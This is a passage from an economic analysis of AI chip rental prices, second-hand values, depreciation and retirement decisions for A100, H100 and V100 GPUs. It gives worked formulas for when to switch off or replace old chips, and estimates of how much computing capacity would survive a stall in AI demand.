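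Some of the companies that publish these prices also have a stake in the market. Ornn, whose index competes with Silicon Data's, helps startups find chips to rent, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. SemiAnalysis also arranges some rentals. According to the guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 in May 2026 and fell back, while Silicon Data's rose slowly, and the two ended within a cent of each other at about $2.64. So a brief spike in a single index is weak evidence of a change in rental prices.

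There is much less price data for the A100. SemiAnalysis has tracked rents only since 2023, when the A100 was already three years old. Silicon Data put its rent at $1.35 an hour in December 2025. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* in 2026 that on-demand rents at neoclouds had risen 15 to 20 percent since January for the A100, H100 and B200. If the A100 began the year near $1.35, its rent would have risen to about $1.60.

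### Kshirsagar's case against the second-hand market

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, wrote the *AI Chip Lifespans* post in December 2025, when H100 rents were near their lowest. He was replying to Nvidia's argument that chips no longer wanted for training find buyers for other work. Kshirsagar accepts that this could justify a life of five or six years, but only if there are enough buyers, they can absorb the old chips before the next generation arrives, and rents show healthy demand.

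He doubts there are enough buyers. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, and the market for old chips was a fraction of that. Most businesses rent their computing. A company that buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and people who can run it, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies that have old chips to sell.

New chips further reduce what people will pay for old ones. Kshirsagar compares this effect to that of Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year. He adds that scarce electricity gives owners another reason to replace old chips.

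His last argument is that rents had already collapsed. He wrote that customers were paying $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, little more than the cost of keeping the machines running.

The numbers don't support that last claim. The Bank of Italy economists estimate that a rack of 72 newer GPUs costs $190,000 a year to run, which is about $0.30 per GPU-hour, and those GPUs use more power than an H100. Even if an H100 cost twice that to run, its owner would keep $1.50 of the $2.10 hourly rent. Rents at that level could still be too low to repay what the owner spent on the chip, which would have been a stronger argument for Kshirsagar to make.

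The A100 rented for 64 percent as much as the H100. He had also expected a much larger gap, since the H100 is a far better chip. But the A100 can read its memory 61 percent as fast as the H100, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a chatbot, so the rents may reflect what customers were using the chips for.

The argument about buyers is also in tension with Kshirsagar's treatment of renting a chip as equivalent to buying one second-hand. If the two are equivalent, the buyers include every business that rents computing, a much larger group than the companies able to run their own servers. A cloud company can also keep its old chips and rent them out for years without selling any.

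The rise in rents during 2026 is harder to reconcile with Kshirsagar's view. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October alone was nearly as much as the annual figure he thought the market couldn't absorb. New chips arrived faster than he had feared, yet old ones became more expensive to rent. He may be right about what a glut would do, but there wasn't one that year.

### Why rents rose in 2026

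SemiAnalysis says most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall sharply as Blackwell chips became available. But late in 2025 more businesses began using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn thinks this demand keeps older chips useful for longer.

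Demand grew faster in early 2026. Customers were using AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and can use far more computing than a chatbot conversation. Image and video generation also added to demand. The annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion in about three months. Anthropic, OpenAI and smaller labs had also raised money from investors and were spending some of it on chips.

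Supply couldn't keep up, partly because memory chips were getting much more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common kinds were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in their memory costs, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

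Power and building space were also scarce. SemiAnalysis lists gas turbines and data-centre space among the things that became more expensive. Kshirsagar expected scarce electricity to push old chips out, but new chips can't run until they have a power connection, and old chips in working data centres already have one. In 2026 that advantage seems to have outweighed the effect Kshirsagar expected.

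AI labs also kept old chips off the market by renewing the contracts on their H100 clusters, some for four more years. SemiAnalysis reports customers renewing at the same rate they had agreed two or three years before. This matters for CoreWeave, which has to find customers for its chips after their first contracts end. SemiAnalysis was describing the whole market, but if CoreWeave's customers renewed on similar terms, its six-year schedule looks much safer than it did in 2025.

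Kress's later claim that some Hopper customers were paying up to twice their original rate is harder to reconcile with the price data. Doubling a 2023 rate of $2.70 would give $5.40, far above either H100 price from October 2026. Even the late-2024 rates of $1.90 to $2.10 would double to about $4. The customers paying double probably started with unusually cheap contracts.

### Zuckerberg's remark

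On a podcast released on 12 October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. He expected Meta to keep using its GPUs after fully depreciating them. Patrick Feeley, who quotes the remark in an essay, notes that Zuckerberg made it while explaining why Meta owns its data centres.

An ageing chip gains value only if its rent rises enough to make up for the shorter time it has left to earn. Suppose an owner in October 2025 expected four more years of rent at $1.70 an hour, with running costs of $0.40 an hour. A year later, with three years left, the rent would have to exceed $2.13 for the remaining earnings to be higher than before. One-year contracts had passed that level by March 2026. Zuckerberg's claim is therefore plausible for H100s, provided owners expected the higher rents to last.

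Zuckerberg said the reason is that "compute continues being constrained." Feeley, who is sympathetic to the idea that AI hardware lasts, says the argument depends on scarcity and that scarcity rarely lasts. Zuckerberg also has some interest in the claim, because Meta reports higher profits if it assumes longer lives for its servers.

### Scarcity and stalls

The 2026 rise shows that newer chips don't make old ones worthless while customers want more computing than they can get. It is weak evidence about what would happen in a stall, which could remove several causes of the rise at once. Investors might stop funding AI labs, and the labs might release chips they had reserved for training. Demand for finished models could fall less, because agents that already do useful work would still be useful if the next model were no better.

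A small loss of demand late in 2026 gives some idea of how rents respond. After the US government announced curbs on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad, Asian neoclouds that had counted on those customers began offering their capacity to Americans. The B300's rent fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The prices come from Liquid Compute, a startup that wants to run an exchange for computing. Rents had already started falling in October, so the curbs may not explain the whole drop.

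The companies that rent chips were under pressure as well. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents and the prices AI companies charge for tokens had moved in opposite directions during the year. Observer reported that Kress told investors token prices had fallen nearly 60 percent since May. After a 60 percent fall, a company has to sell 2.5 times as many tokens from each chip to cover the same rent. Better software and growing demand may make that possible for a while.

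Customers' spending on AI was slowing too. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), a Greek account of the same price trends, cites Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, as saying that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because cheap models now do much of the work.

Signs of spare capacity appeared in late November. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, cut the rent it charged for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, around the time Anthropic handed chips back, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Waters (2026) points out in *The Pump Before the Dump* that about five weeks earlier, Musk had told investors that cloud companies were hounding SpaceX for more computing. Brokers said that some AI startups had rented too many servers and were quietly renting them out again, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers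 They Don’t Need*.

The general rent indices from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn were still fairly steady in early December, according to 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？*, a Taiwanese article that relays reports from the American technology press. The indices use data mostly from neoclouds, so they may miss what the largest cloud companies charge. The article also relays a report that prices for multi-year contracts had dropped sharply. Together, these reports would suggest that the market expects lower rents in the next few years.

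Investors may soon be able to check this against a public forecast. Futures tied to the one-year rental price of an H100 or a newer Nvidia chip began trading in Europe on 3 December, according to the press release *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026).

### What used chips sell for

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 V100s entirely from second-hand parts and ran AI models on it for a year. They also collected resale prices, mostly for the card without a server. The table compares their March 2026 prices with the book value of a chip bought at launch and depreciated evenly over six years. The H100's launch price is the Epoch AI figure from the earlier comparison of chip generations.

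| Chip | Age | Launch price | Price in March 2026 | Book value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | 7 years 10 months | $10,000 | $60 | $0 |
| A100, 40 GB | 5 years 10 months | $12,000 | $1,900 | $333 |
| H100 | 3 years 5 months | $34,000 | $18,500 | $14,600 |

For the earliest buyers, all three chips were worth at least their book value on a six-year depreciation schedule. Later buyers did worse. An A100 bought for $12,000 in May 2022 would have had a book value of $4,333 in March 2026, more than twice its resale price. An H100 bought at its launch price in March 2024 would have had a book value of $22,700, about $4,200 above its resale price. Resale prices depend partly on the design's age, regardless of when the chip was bought.

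The H100 price also dates from a shortage, so it might be much lower in an ordinary year. V100 prices fell despite the shortage. Cao and colleagues paid $215 each for V100s in May 2024 and $170 in July, and by March 2026 the price was $50 to $60. V100s use so much electricity per token that the team's cluster was cheaper overall than new hardware only where power was cheap.

Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to the prices:

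price = launch price × e^(−(age ÷ τ)^β)

Here τ sets the timescale, and a β above 1 means the price falls by a growing percentage as the chip ages. For the A100, the researchers found a τ of 61.7 months and a β of 4.66, which would put its price below $200 by May 2027. This forecast deserves little trust because they had no resale prices from the first three or four years of either chip's life. Their V100 curve also implies a price of about $700 in May 2024, when they paid $215. Buying in bulk may explain some of that difference.

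### An A100 that pays for itself in four months

The A100's resale price looks far too low relative to its rent. At a rent of $1.02 an hour, well below Silicon Data's $1.35, and a cash operating cost of $0.40 an hour for power, cooling, space and upkeep, the chip earns $0.62 an hour. If it is rented all the time, it earns $14.88 a day and recovers a $1,900 purchase price in 128 days. At $1.35 an hour, it would take 83 days. If buyers could really earn these returns, investors would buy used A100s until the price rose.

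This may be partly because the two prices are for different chips. The $1,900 price is for the version with 40 gigabytes of memory. Cao and colleagues also list an A100 at $5,800, probably the 80-gigabyte version, since their hardware comparison uses that one. At a rent of $1.35, that card would still pay for itself quickly, in 254 days.

A card can't earn anything, though, until it is in a server with processors, memory and network links. The V100 cluster's 128 cards would have cost only $7,680 in March 2026, while the whole system would have cost about $22,000. Nearly two-thirds of that total was for parts other than the GPUs, even though those parts were second-hand too.

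The rent also pays for the cloud company's building, power, network connection, software and staff who deal with faults. Used cards may have no warranty, and the buyer has to find the bad ones. Cao and colleagues tested their GPUs before using them and kept 10 percent extra as spares. A chip also earns nothing while its owner looks for a customer.

The next table shows how much these costs could matter. The $6,000 for a card with its share of a server and network is an invented figure, as is the 60 percent occupancy. The cash operating cost stays at $0.40 an hour, whether or not anyone rents the chip.

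| Cost per chip | Share of hours rented | Days to earn it back at $1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,900 (bare card) | 100% | 128 |
| $6,000 (card, server and network) | 100% | 403 |
| $6,000 (card, server and network) | 60% | 1,179 |

In the last case the buyer waits more than three years to recover the cost of a chip that is already nearly six years old, and rents may fall in the meantime, so a resale price of $1,900 looks reasonable. The owner of an A100 already running in a data centre is in a much better position, because selling the card would bring in $1,900 once, while keeping it could earn over $5,000 a year if customers rented it all the time.

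### The earnings of an H100 bought in 2023

An owner who bought early could collect high rents before they fell. Suppose an H100 went into service in July 2023 and cost $50,000, including its share of the server, network and installation. The owner rents it out on one-year contracts, each priced at the middle of SemiAnalysis's range when the contract starts, and pays $0.40 an hour in cash operating costs. Customers use it all year. The purchase cost is again an assumption, and the calculation leaves out interest and sales costs.

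| Contract starts | Rent per hour | Earnings in the year | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $2.98 | $22,600 | $22,600 |
| July 2024 | $2.30 | $16,600 | $39,200 |
| July 2025 | $1.85 | $12,700 | $51,900 |
| July 2026 | $2.40 | $17,500 | $69,400 |

The last row uses the April 2026 rate for money the owner would collect by July 2027. The chip earns back its cost after about two years and ten months. It brings in nearly 80 percent more in its first year than in its third, which fits the case for charging more depreciation in the early years. Income recovers in the fourth year, which almost nobody would have forecast.

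Posted prices would make the early years look even better. SemiAnalysis's composite index averaged $5.95 an hour over the first twelve months. At that rate the chip would have earned $48,600 in a year, nearly its whole cost, but few owners could have found customers for every hour at that price.

How much a buyer recovers before a stall depends heavily on the date of purchase. If another company paid the same $50,000 for an H100 that went into service in July 2025, it would earn $12,700 in the first year and $17,500 in the second. A stall in July 2027 would leave that company almost $20,000 short of recovering its money, while the 2023 buyer would already be $19,400 ahead.

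## When it pays to switch an old chip off

A company that put an H100 into service in July 2025 could be almost $20,000 short of recovering its money if AI stalled two years later. Whether it should keep the chip running depends on future rental income, running costs and whether the site has electricity to spare. The loss doesn't affect that decision, because the money is already spent.

### The rule when there is power to spare

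An owner with spare power and space should run a chip as long as

r > c

Here r is the average rent per hour, counting unrented hours as zero, and c is the cash operating cost per hour, counting only what the owner would save by switching the chip off.

The rule doesn't include the purchase price, the book value or the speed of newer chips, so a better chip affects the decision only if it lowers r. A company that uses its own chips, as Meta does, can set r to what it would pay to rent the same computing elsewhere.

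### What an A100 and an H100 cost to run

The A100's rated power is 400 watts and the H100's is 700, but the equipment around them uses electricity too. Epoch AI estimates that at peak load the rest of the server multiplies a chip's power use by 1.53, other computing equipment by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by 1.4. Multiplied together, these factors come to 2.44, so an H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts (kW) from the grid. The estimate relies largely on specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems, so it is only a rough guide to older chips.

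The table assumes that electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), that space costs $150 a month for each kilowatt of computing equipment, and that staff, repairs and spare parts cost $0.10 an hour per chip. These prices are illustrative, and real ones vary a good deal from site to site.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, with servers, network and cooling | 0.98 kW | 1.71 kW |
| Electricity per hour | $0.08 | $0.14 |
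| Space per hour | $0.14 | $0.25 |
| Upkeep per hour | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Cash operating cost per hour | $0.32 | $0.49 |

The $0.40 an hour in the earlier examples lies between the two totals. At these costs, the owner saves money by switching off an A100 when its rent averages less than $0.32 an hour, and an H100 when its rent averages less than $0.49. H100 rents would have to fall by more than four-fifths from their October 2026 level to drop below that threshold. If customers rented the chips only 60 percent of the time, the break-even rents would rise to about $0.54 and $0.81, or somewhat less because idle chips use less power.

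The rent at which an owner should switch a chip off also depends on which costs would continue afterwards. An owner who can't get out of a lease pays for the space either way, which lowers the thresholds to $0.18 for the A100 and $0.24 for the H100. Expensive electricity raises them. At $0.30 per kWh, with space and upkeep included, they would be $0.54 and $0.86.

Actual power use can be well below Epoch AI's peak estimate. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that the 1,456 H100s at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, used 10,299 megawatt-hours a year, including storage and cooling. That averages 0.81 kW per chip, even though the chips were busy about 88 percent of the time. Part of the reason is Jean Zay's efficient warm-water cooling. The chips must also have run well below their rated power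 on average, since the servers and storage together used only 0.67 kW per chip. At 0.81 kW, electricity for an H100 would cost about 6 cents an hour instead of 14.

The A100 has the lower threshold per chip, but owners might still switch it off first in a slump. If customers paid only for calculations, an H100 could do an A100's work for about $0.15 in running costs, half the A100's cost. On work limited by memory speed, the H100's running costs for the same output would be about $0.30, almost equal to the A100's.

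### The rule when power is scarce

If a site has no spare electricity, each new chip has to take power from old ones. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) says that computing per watt now matters more than computing per dollar of total cost, because electricity for new data centres is so hard to get.

But the owner still has to pay for the new chip. Replacement makes sense only if

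(r_new − c_new − a) ÷ k_new > (r_old − c_old) ÷ k_old

where r and c are the hourly rent and cash operating cost of each chip, and k is its power use in kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. The remaining symbol, a, is the hourly payment that would repay the new chip's price with interest:

a = P × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^−n) ÷ 8,760

P is the new chip's installed price, n is the number of years it has to earn that back, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. i is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect. The formula includes no capital payment for the old chip because its price is already spent.

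### Replacing an A100 with a B200

Suppose an A100 rents for $1.35 an hour, Silicon Data's figure for December 2025, and a B200 rents for $4.60, as in the earlier comparison with the H100. By the same method as before, the B200 uses 2.44 kW and costs $0.65 an hour to run. Excluding the cost of space, it would cost $0.30 an hour, which matches the Bank of Italy economists' estimate for similar chips.

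The B200's rack price works out to $41,700 per GPU. At a 10 percent cost of capital, with five years of use and no resale value, that comes to a payment of $1.26 an hour. The B200 therefore clears $4.60 − $0.65 − $1.26 = $2.69 an hour, or $1.10 per kWh. The A100 clears $1.03 an hour, or $1.05 per kWh.

Replacing A100s with B200s pays, but only slightly. One megawatt can power about 1,025 A100s or 410 B200s. The owner would spend about $17 million on the B200s and gain roughly $430,000 a year after covering their cost. The next table shows what the B200 would net per kWh at other prices and costs of capital.

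| Installed price of the B200 | Capital at 5% | Capital at 10% | Capital at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $1.29 | $1.25 | $1.15 |
| $41,700 | $1.17 | $1.10 | $0.97 |
| $60,000 | $0.97 | $0.88 | $0.68 |

The owner should keep the A100 wherever the figure is below $1.05. If capital costs 10 percent, the B200 stops being worth buying at about $45,700. At a price of $41,700, it stops being worth buying when capital costs a little under 14 percent. Two companies with the same chips and the same electricity shortage could therefore reasonably make different choices if one borrows more cheaply. A company that can't borrow at all may have to keep its A100s however good the B200 is, which is why Goedecke expects cash-poor companies to keep running old chips profitably after a crash.

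The example leaves out some costs and benefits of the swap. Selling the 2.5 A100s that each B200 replaces would bring in $4,750 at the March 2026 price of $1,900 each, which favours replacement. The rent lost during the swap and the cost of adding liquid cooling to a hall built for air-cooled servers favour keeping the old chips.

Falling rents also favour the old chip, because the payments on a new one stay the same. If rents for both chips halved, the A100 would clear $0.36 per kWh, while a B200 bought for $41,700 at a 10 percent cost of capital would clear only $0.16. The A100 would be the better choice at every combination of price and cost of capital in the table. A slump that leaves rents above running costs would therefore remove much of the reason to replace old chips.

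### Can new chips make old ones uneconomic at any rent?

If power is plentiful, an old chip is worth running whenever its rent exceeds its running cost, however efficient newer chips are. An A100 that costs $0.32 an hour to run makes money at any rent above that.

If power is scarce, whether the claim is right depends on how much more customers pay for the new chip. The B200 in the example rents for 3.4 times as much as the A100. If that ratio held, the B200 would be worth buying only while the A100 rented for more than about $1.22. At A100 rents between $0.32 and $1.22, the A100 would be the better use of the electricity. But if customers paid strictly for 16-bit speed, the claim would be right, because the B200 would rent for 7.2 times as much as the A100 and would be the better choice at every rent that covered the A100's running costs.

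Even where power is plentiful, new chips can make old ones unprofitable to run by lowering rents. A B200 must earn $1.91 an hour to cover its running costs and purchase price. If companies kept adding B200s until rents fell to that level, an A100 could rent for at most $0.26 an hour for work limited by calculation speed, which is less than it costs to run. For work limited by memory speed, it could rent for up to $0.49 an hour, enough to justify keeping it on.

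Rents could fall further only if there were already too many chips. Companies would then stop buying B200s, but they would keep running the ones they had at any rent above $0.65 an hour, because those chips would already be paid for too. If B200s rented for that little, competition from them would cap an A100's rent at $0.09 to $0.17 an hour, depending on the work. A deep enough glut could therefore shut down most A100s even if nobody bought another new chip.

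### When cloud companies have retired chips

Cloud companies have withdrawn three older generations of Nvidia chips, though not all at the same age. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.

| Chip | Released | Cloud | Withdrawn | Years after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | Azure | September 2023 | About 9 |
| K80 | 2014 | Google Cloud | May 2024 | 9 to 10 |
| P100 | 2016 | Azure | September 2023 | About 7 |
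| P100 | 2016 | Google Cloud | September 2026 | About 10 |
| V100 | 2017 | Azure | September 2025 to June 2026, by region | 8 to 9 |

The K80 and P100 dates for Azure come from Microsoft's *Migrate your NC and NC_Promo series virtual machines by September 6, 2023* and *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*. Microsoft had planned to retire the K80 a year earlier but postponed the retirement after customer feedback. So some customers still wanted a chip that was then about eight years old.

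Google Cloud's *NVIDIA P100 end of support* gives a last day for the P100 three years later than Azure's. Both companies offered the same chip, so its age and efficiency alone can't explain the different dates. Microsoft says it retires old hardware because more powerful GPUs become available and to keep its service reliable. Those reasons leave room for a company's own judgement about how many kinds of server to support.

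Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* quotes an inference from Azure's dates that the K80, P100 and P40 had service lives of seven to nine years. This overstates how long many chips worked, because a cloud company keeps buying the same design for several years. A V100 that Microsoft installed in 2020 would have served for only five or six years. A withdrawal date also doesn't show how many chips were still in use on the last day. Ornn has some commercial interest in the subject, since it recommends that data centres look into financial products to manage depreciation risk.

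Google Cloud also plans to shut down its P4 and T4 services, which use smaller Nvidia chips, in August 2027. TWSC, a Taiwanese cloud company, started to phase out V100s and T4s at the end of August 2026, according to its *202608 Service Upgrade and Retirement of Selected Old Generation GPU Resource Models*.

The A100 has not reached this stage at the largest clouds. Shekhar (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, wrote in September 2025 that Microsoft had announced no retirement date for it. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that Amazon had retired A100s only when they failed and that there was still demand for them, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), a machine-written report of the interview.

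Garman's remark is weaker evidence than it seems. Amazon's oldest A100s were less than six years old, so its original six-year schedule already implied keeping them all. He also attributed part of the demand to customers whose scientific calculations need more numerical precision than Blackwell chips are suited to. Those customers might keep some A100s busy in an AI slump, but their demand is little guide to how many A100s AI companies would want.

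Efficiency alone may not decide when an old chip is worth switching off. In December 2025, Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, probably the TPU v3, from 2018, and the TPU v2, from 2017. By Jouppi and colleagues' figures, Google's 2025 chip, Ironwood, has about 29 times the TPU v2's peak performance per watt when Ironwood uses 8-bit numbers, and about 15 times when it uses 16-bit numbers. If Google kept any TPU v2s fully busy despite that gap, it presumably had sites where the power had no better use.

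Jean Zay's operators move old chips to easier work instead of retiring them. Léobet and colleagues report that the GPUs are used intensively for five to six years, during which they are busy 85 to 94 percent of the time, and then for several more years in less demanding roles. On this basis, the researchers spread the carbon emissions from making the H100s over ten years. That lifetime is a forecast, since the H100s arrived only in 2024. A public laboratory doesn't have to find paying customers for its old chips, so the operators' practice shows mainly that the hardware can stay useful for that long.

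Titan's operators could have kept it running in 2019, but Goedecke notes that it made more sense to put the money and maintenance effort into its successor, Summit. Summit's V100s ran from 2018 to 2024.

### Software support

An old chip also needs software that still works on it. Programs for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs generally rely on CUDA, the company's programming platform. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2025) state that version 13.0 removed support for building programs for Volta, the V100's architecture, and two older architectures. Nvidia's libraries of mathematical routines also dropped support for all three in that version.

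Developers can still build programs for V100s with CUDA 12, and existing programs keep running. The chips also need a driver, the software that lets a computer's operating system use them. According to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, the last driver that works with the V100 will have support until the middle of 2028, when the chip will be about eleven years old.

PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, has also dropped the V100 from its CUDA 12.8 version because keeping it prevented an update to one of Nvidia's libraries, according to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*. PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* says the next release kept an older CUDA 12.6 version for such chips. Nvidia's *End of Life Notices* record that its AI software package for businesses dropped the V100 in May 2026,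 though a long-term version still supports it.

This kind of ageing matters most when models change. A company that runs the same model on the same software every night may hardly notice it, but one that wants to run a newly released model on V100s may have to write its own code, which can cost more than the chips save. After mid-2028, V100 owners will also have to run the driver without security fixes, which a cloud company with outside customers could hardly accept. Nvidia has announced no such dates for the A100, but on the same timetable, new CUDA versions would drop it around 2028 and driver support would end around 2031.

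### Switching off, storing, selling and scrapping

"Retired" can describe chips in very different conditions. When Microsoft retires a cloud service, customers lose access on a fixed date, but Microsoft doesn't state in its notices what happens to the chips.

| What the owner does | What the owner still pays | What it takes to use the chip again |
|---|---|---|
| Switches it off in place | Space and some upkeep | Power, tests and repairs |
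| Stores it | Storage space | A site with power and cooling, reinstallation and tests |
| Sells it | Nothing | A buyer with a suitable server |
| Scraps it | Removal, less any scrap value | Not possible |

Selling moves a chip to someone who expects to earn more from it, perhaps because their electricity is cheaper. Cao and colleagues ran their second-hand V100s for a year, so a chip that leaves one data centre may soon be running in another. But a sale can split a large cluster into small lots, and the chips may never work together on one job again.

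Paying for years of storage makes little sense for a V100 card worth about $60, and scrapping it may be cheaper than finding a buyer. An H100 worth thousands of dollars is much more likely to be sold or kept.

Stopping and restarting also costs money, so an owner may sensibly run a chip at a small loss for a while. If the owner expects low rents to last for T hours and would have to pay R to bring the chip back afterwards, switching off pays only when

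(c − r) × T > R

Suppose an A100's rent falls to $0.25 an hour, 7 cents less than its running costs, and a restart would cost $500 for tests, repairs and staff time. The owner should switch it off only if the slump is likely to last longer than about ten months. If a chip that is already off would run for a year after a restart, the rent has to exceed running costs by about 6 cents an hour to recover the $500, so the chip should stay off until the rent reaches $0.38. Between $0.25 and $0.38, one of two identical chips could reasonably be running and the other idle because of what rents had been earlier.

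### What restarting a stored cluster takes

A stored chip needs a site with electricity and cooling to run again, and whether it can use its old power connection depends partly on why it was switched off. If the owner switched it off because rents were too low, the connection may still be unused, and the owner can turn the chip back on when rents recover. If a B200 replaced it, the B200 now uses that power, so the old chip needs a connection somewhere else. If the owner stopped paying for the site altogether, the landlord may have promised the power to someone else.

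The owner also needs the rest of the cluster, including servers, network switches, cables and data storage. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google couldn't use a TPU v3 supercomputer until staff had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable. From TPU v4 onwards, Google connected its racks through optical switches, which can change the links between racks in milliseconds. It could then put each rack of 64 chips to work as soon as it was ready.

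The same switches let a large system work around broken racks. An Ironwood supercomputer has 144 racks, and four jobs of 2,048 chips each need 128 of them together, so up to 16 racks could fail to restart and the system could still run all four jobs. In a cluster that can't do this, staff may have to repair more machines before a large job can start.

Chips should be tested before any long job, since a chip can start up normally and still give wrong answers. Ironwood has built-in tests that run before chips enter service and during operation, and it repeats some calculations to catch occasional errors. An owner of older chips would have to use software checks. To restart chips after years in storage, the owner would also need spare parts that the manufacturer may no longer make, and copies of the old drivers and programs. Engineers who know the system would save a lot of time, but most would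 probably have found other jobs during a long stall.

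## How much computing power would survive a stall

The computing power available for a restart depends on how many chips exist when the stall begins, how old they are, and how many break or leave the data centres before it ends. Epoch AI has good public estimates of the number of chips, and their ages can be estimated from how fast the total has grown. Loss rates are much less certain, and published models use very different values.

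### The size of the stock

The installed stock is the total computing power of all accelerators in place. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that total sales had reached 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were still waiting to be installed. According to Epoch AI, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at that point if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Working capacity would therefore keep rising for some months after the last order, by 25 to 67 percent on these figures, if owners installed the chips they had bought.

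The computing power sold each quarter has since kept growing, at a rate of 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. The total grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it kept that pace throughout 2026, it would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of December. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted 40 million for that date and 100 million a year later.

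These totals are rough. Most of the estimates for individual chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 percent range whose top is about twice its bottom. The database leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI thinks retirements have little effect on the total while deployments grow this fast. That is reasonable, but in a stall, retirements could become the main thing that changes the total.

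### How old chips lose share without disappearing

An old chip's share of the world's computing power can shrink just because new chips arrive, so a shrinking share does not necessarily mean that the chip is going out of use. An older set of estimates for Nvidia's data-centre chips shows how strong this dilution can be. Epoch AI started from Nvidia's revenue, assumed that data centres it didn't know about had bought the same mix of chips as those it did, and subtracted chips that had probably failed. The table gives the results in units of 10²⁰ operations per second.

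| Generation | Late 2022 | Share | Late 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (V100) | 1.1 | 12% | 0.8 | 2% |
| Ampere (A100 and related chips) | 7.4 | 87% | 8.2 | 21% |
| Hopper (H100 and related chips) | – | – | 30 | 77% |
| Total | 8.5 | | 39 | |

Ampere's share fell by three-quarters while its computing power rose by 11 percent. If its computing power had stayed at its late 2022 level, its share would have fallen to 19 percent. If Nvidia had stopped selling chips at the end of 2022, Ampere would still have made up close to 87 percent of a much smaller total.

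The table may overstate A100 sales. Epoch AI later estimated, chip by chip, that Nvidia sold about 730,000 A100s and A800s (the version for China) in 2022, less than half of what the older series implies for Ampere that year. The older series may also count other Ampere chips. But if Nvidia did sell fewer A100s than the table suggests, Hopper diluted them even more.

### A fast-growing stock is young

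When a stock grows quickly, most of it is new. If it multiplies by g every year and nothing leaves,

share less than one year old = 1 − 1 ÷ g

average age in years = 1 ÷ ln g

Epoch AI's data show that the total computing power of Nvidia chips grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019. At that rate, 57 percent of the computing power (1 − 1 ÷ 2.3) is less than a year old. The other growth rates in the table are the latest rate for all chips and the average since 2022.

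| Growth per year | Less than one year old | More than three years old | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 57% | 8% | 1.2 years |
| 2.6-fold | 62% | 6% | 1.0 years |
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 3% | 0.8 years |

This holds within a single chip design too. The H100 began shipping in volume in October 2022, but based on Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, 74 percent of the H100s and H200s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 were sold that year. The whole stock is somewhat older when measured by number of chips rather than computing power, because each old chip contributes less computing power.

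When a stall follows a boom, most of the installed computing power is in nearly new chips. If every chip lasted exactly five years, 92 percent of the computing power would remain after two years of stall, and 57 percent after four. It would decline much sooner if the chips were, on average, already halfway through their lives.

### Survival at different loss rates

The simplest model of losses assumes that a chip is equally likely to fail at any age. If h is the yearly loss rate,

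share left after t years = e^(−h × t)

An annual loss rate of 0.3 removes 26 percent of the chips in the first year, rather than 30 percent, because the model applies losses continuously to a shrinking stock. In the table, the 1 percent rate is close to the replacement rates on the Delta supercomputer, and the 9 percent rate comes from counting each chip or memory fault that interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training as a dead chip.

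| Yearly loss rate | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 9% | 91% | 76% | 58% |
| 30% | 74% | 41% | 17% |

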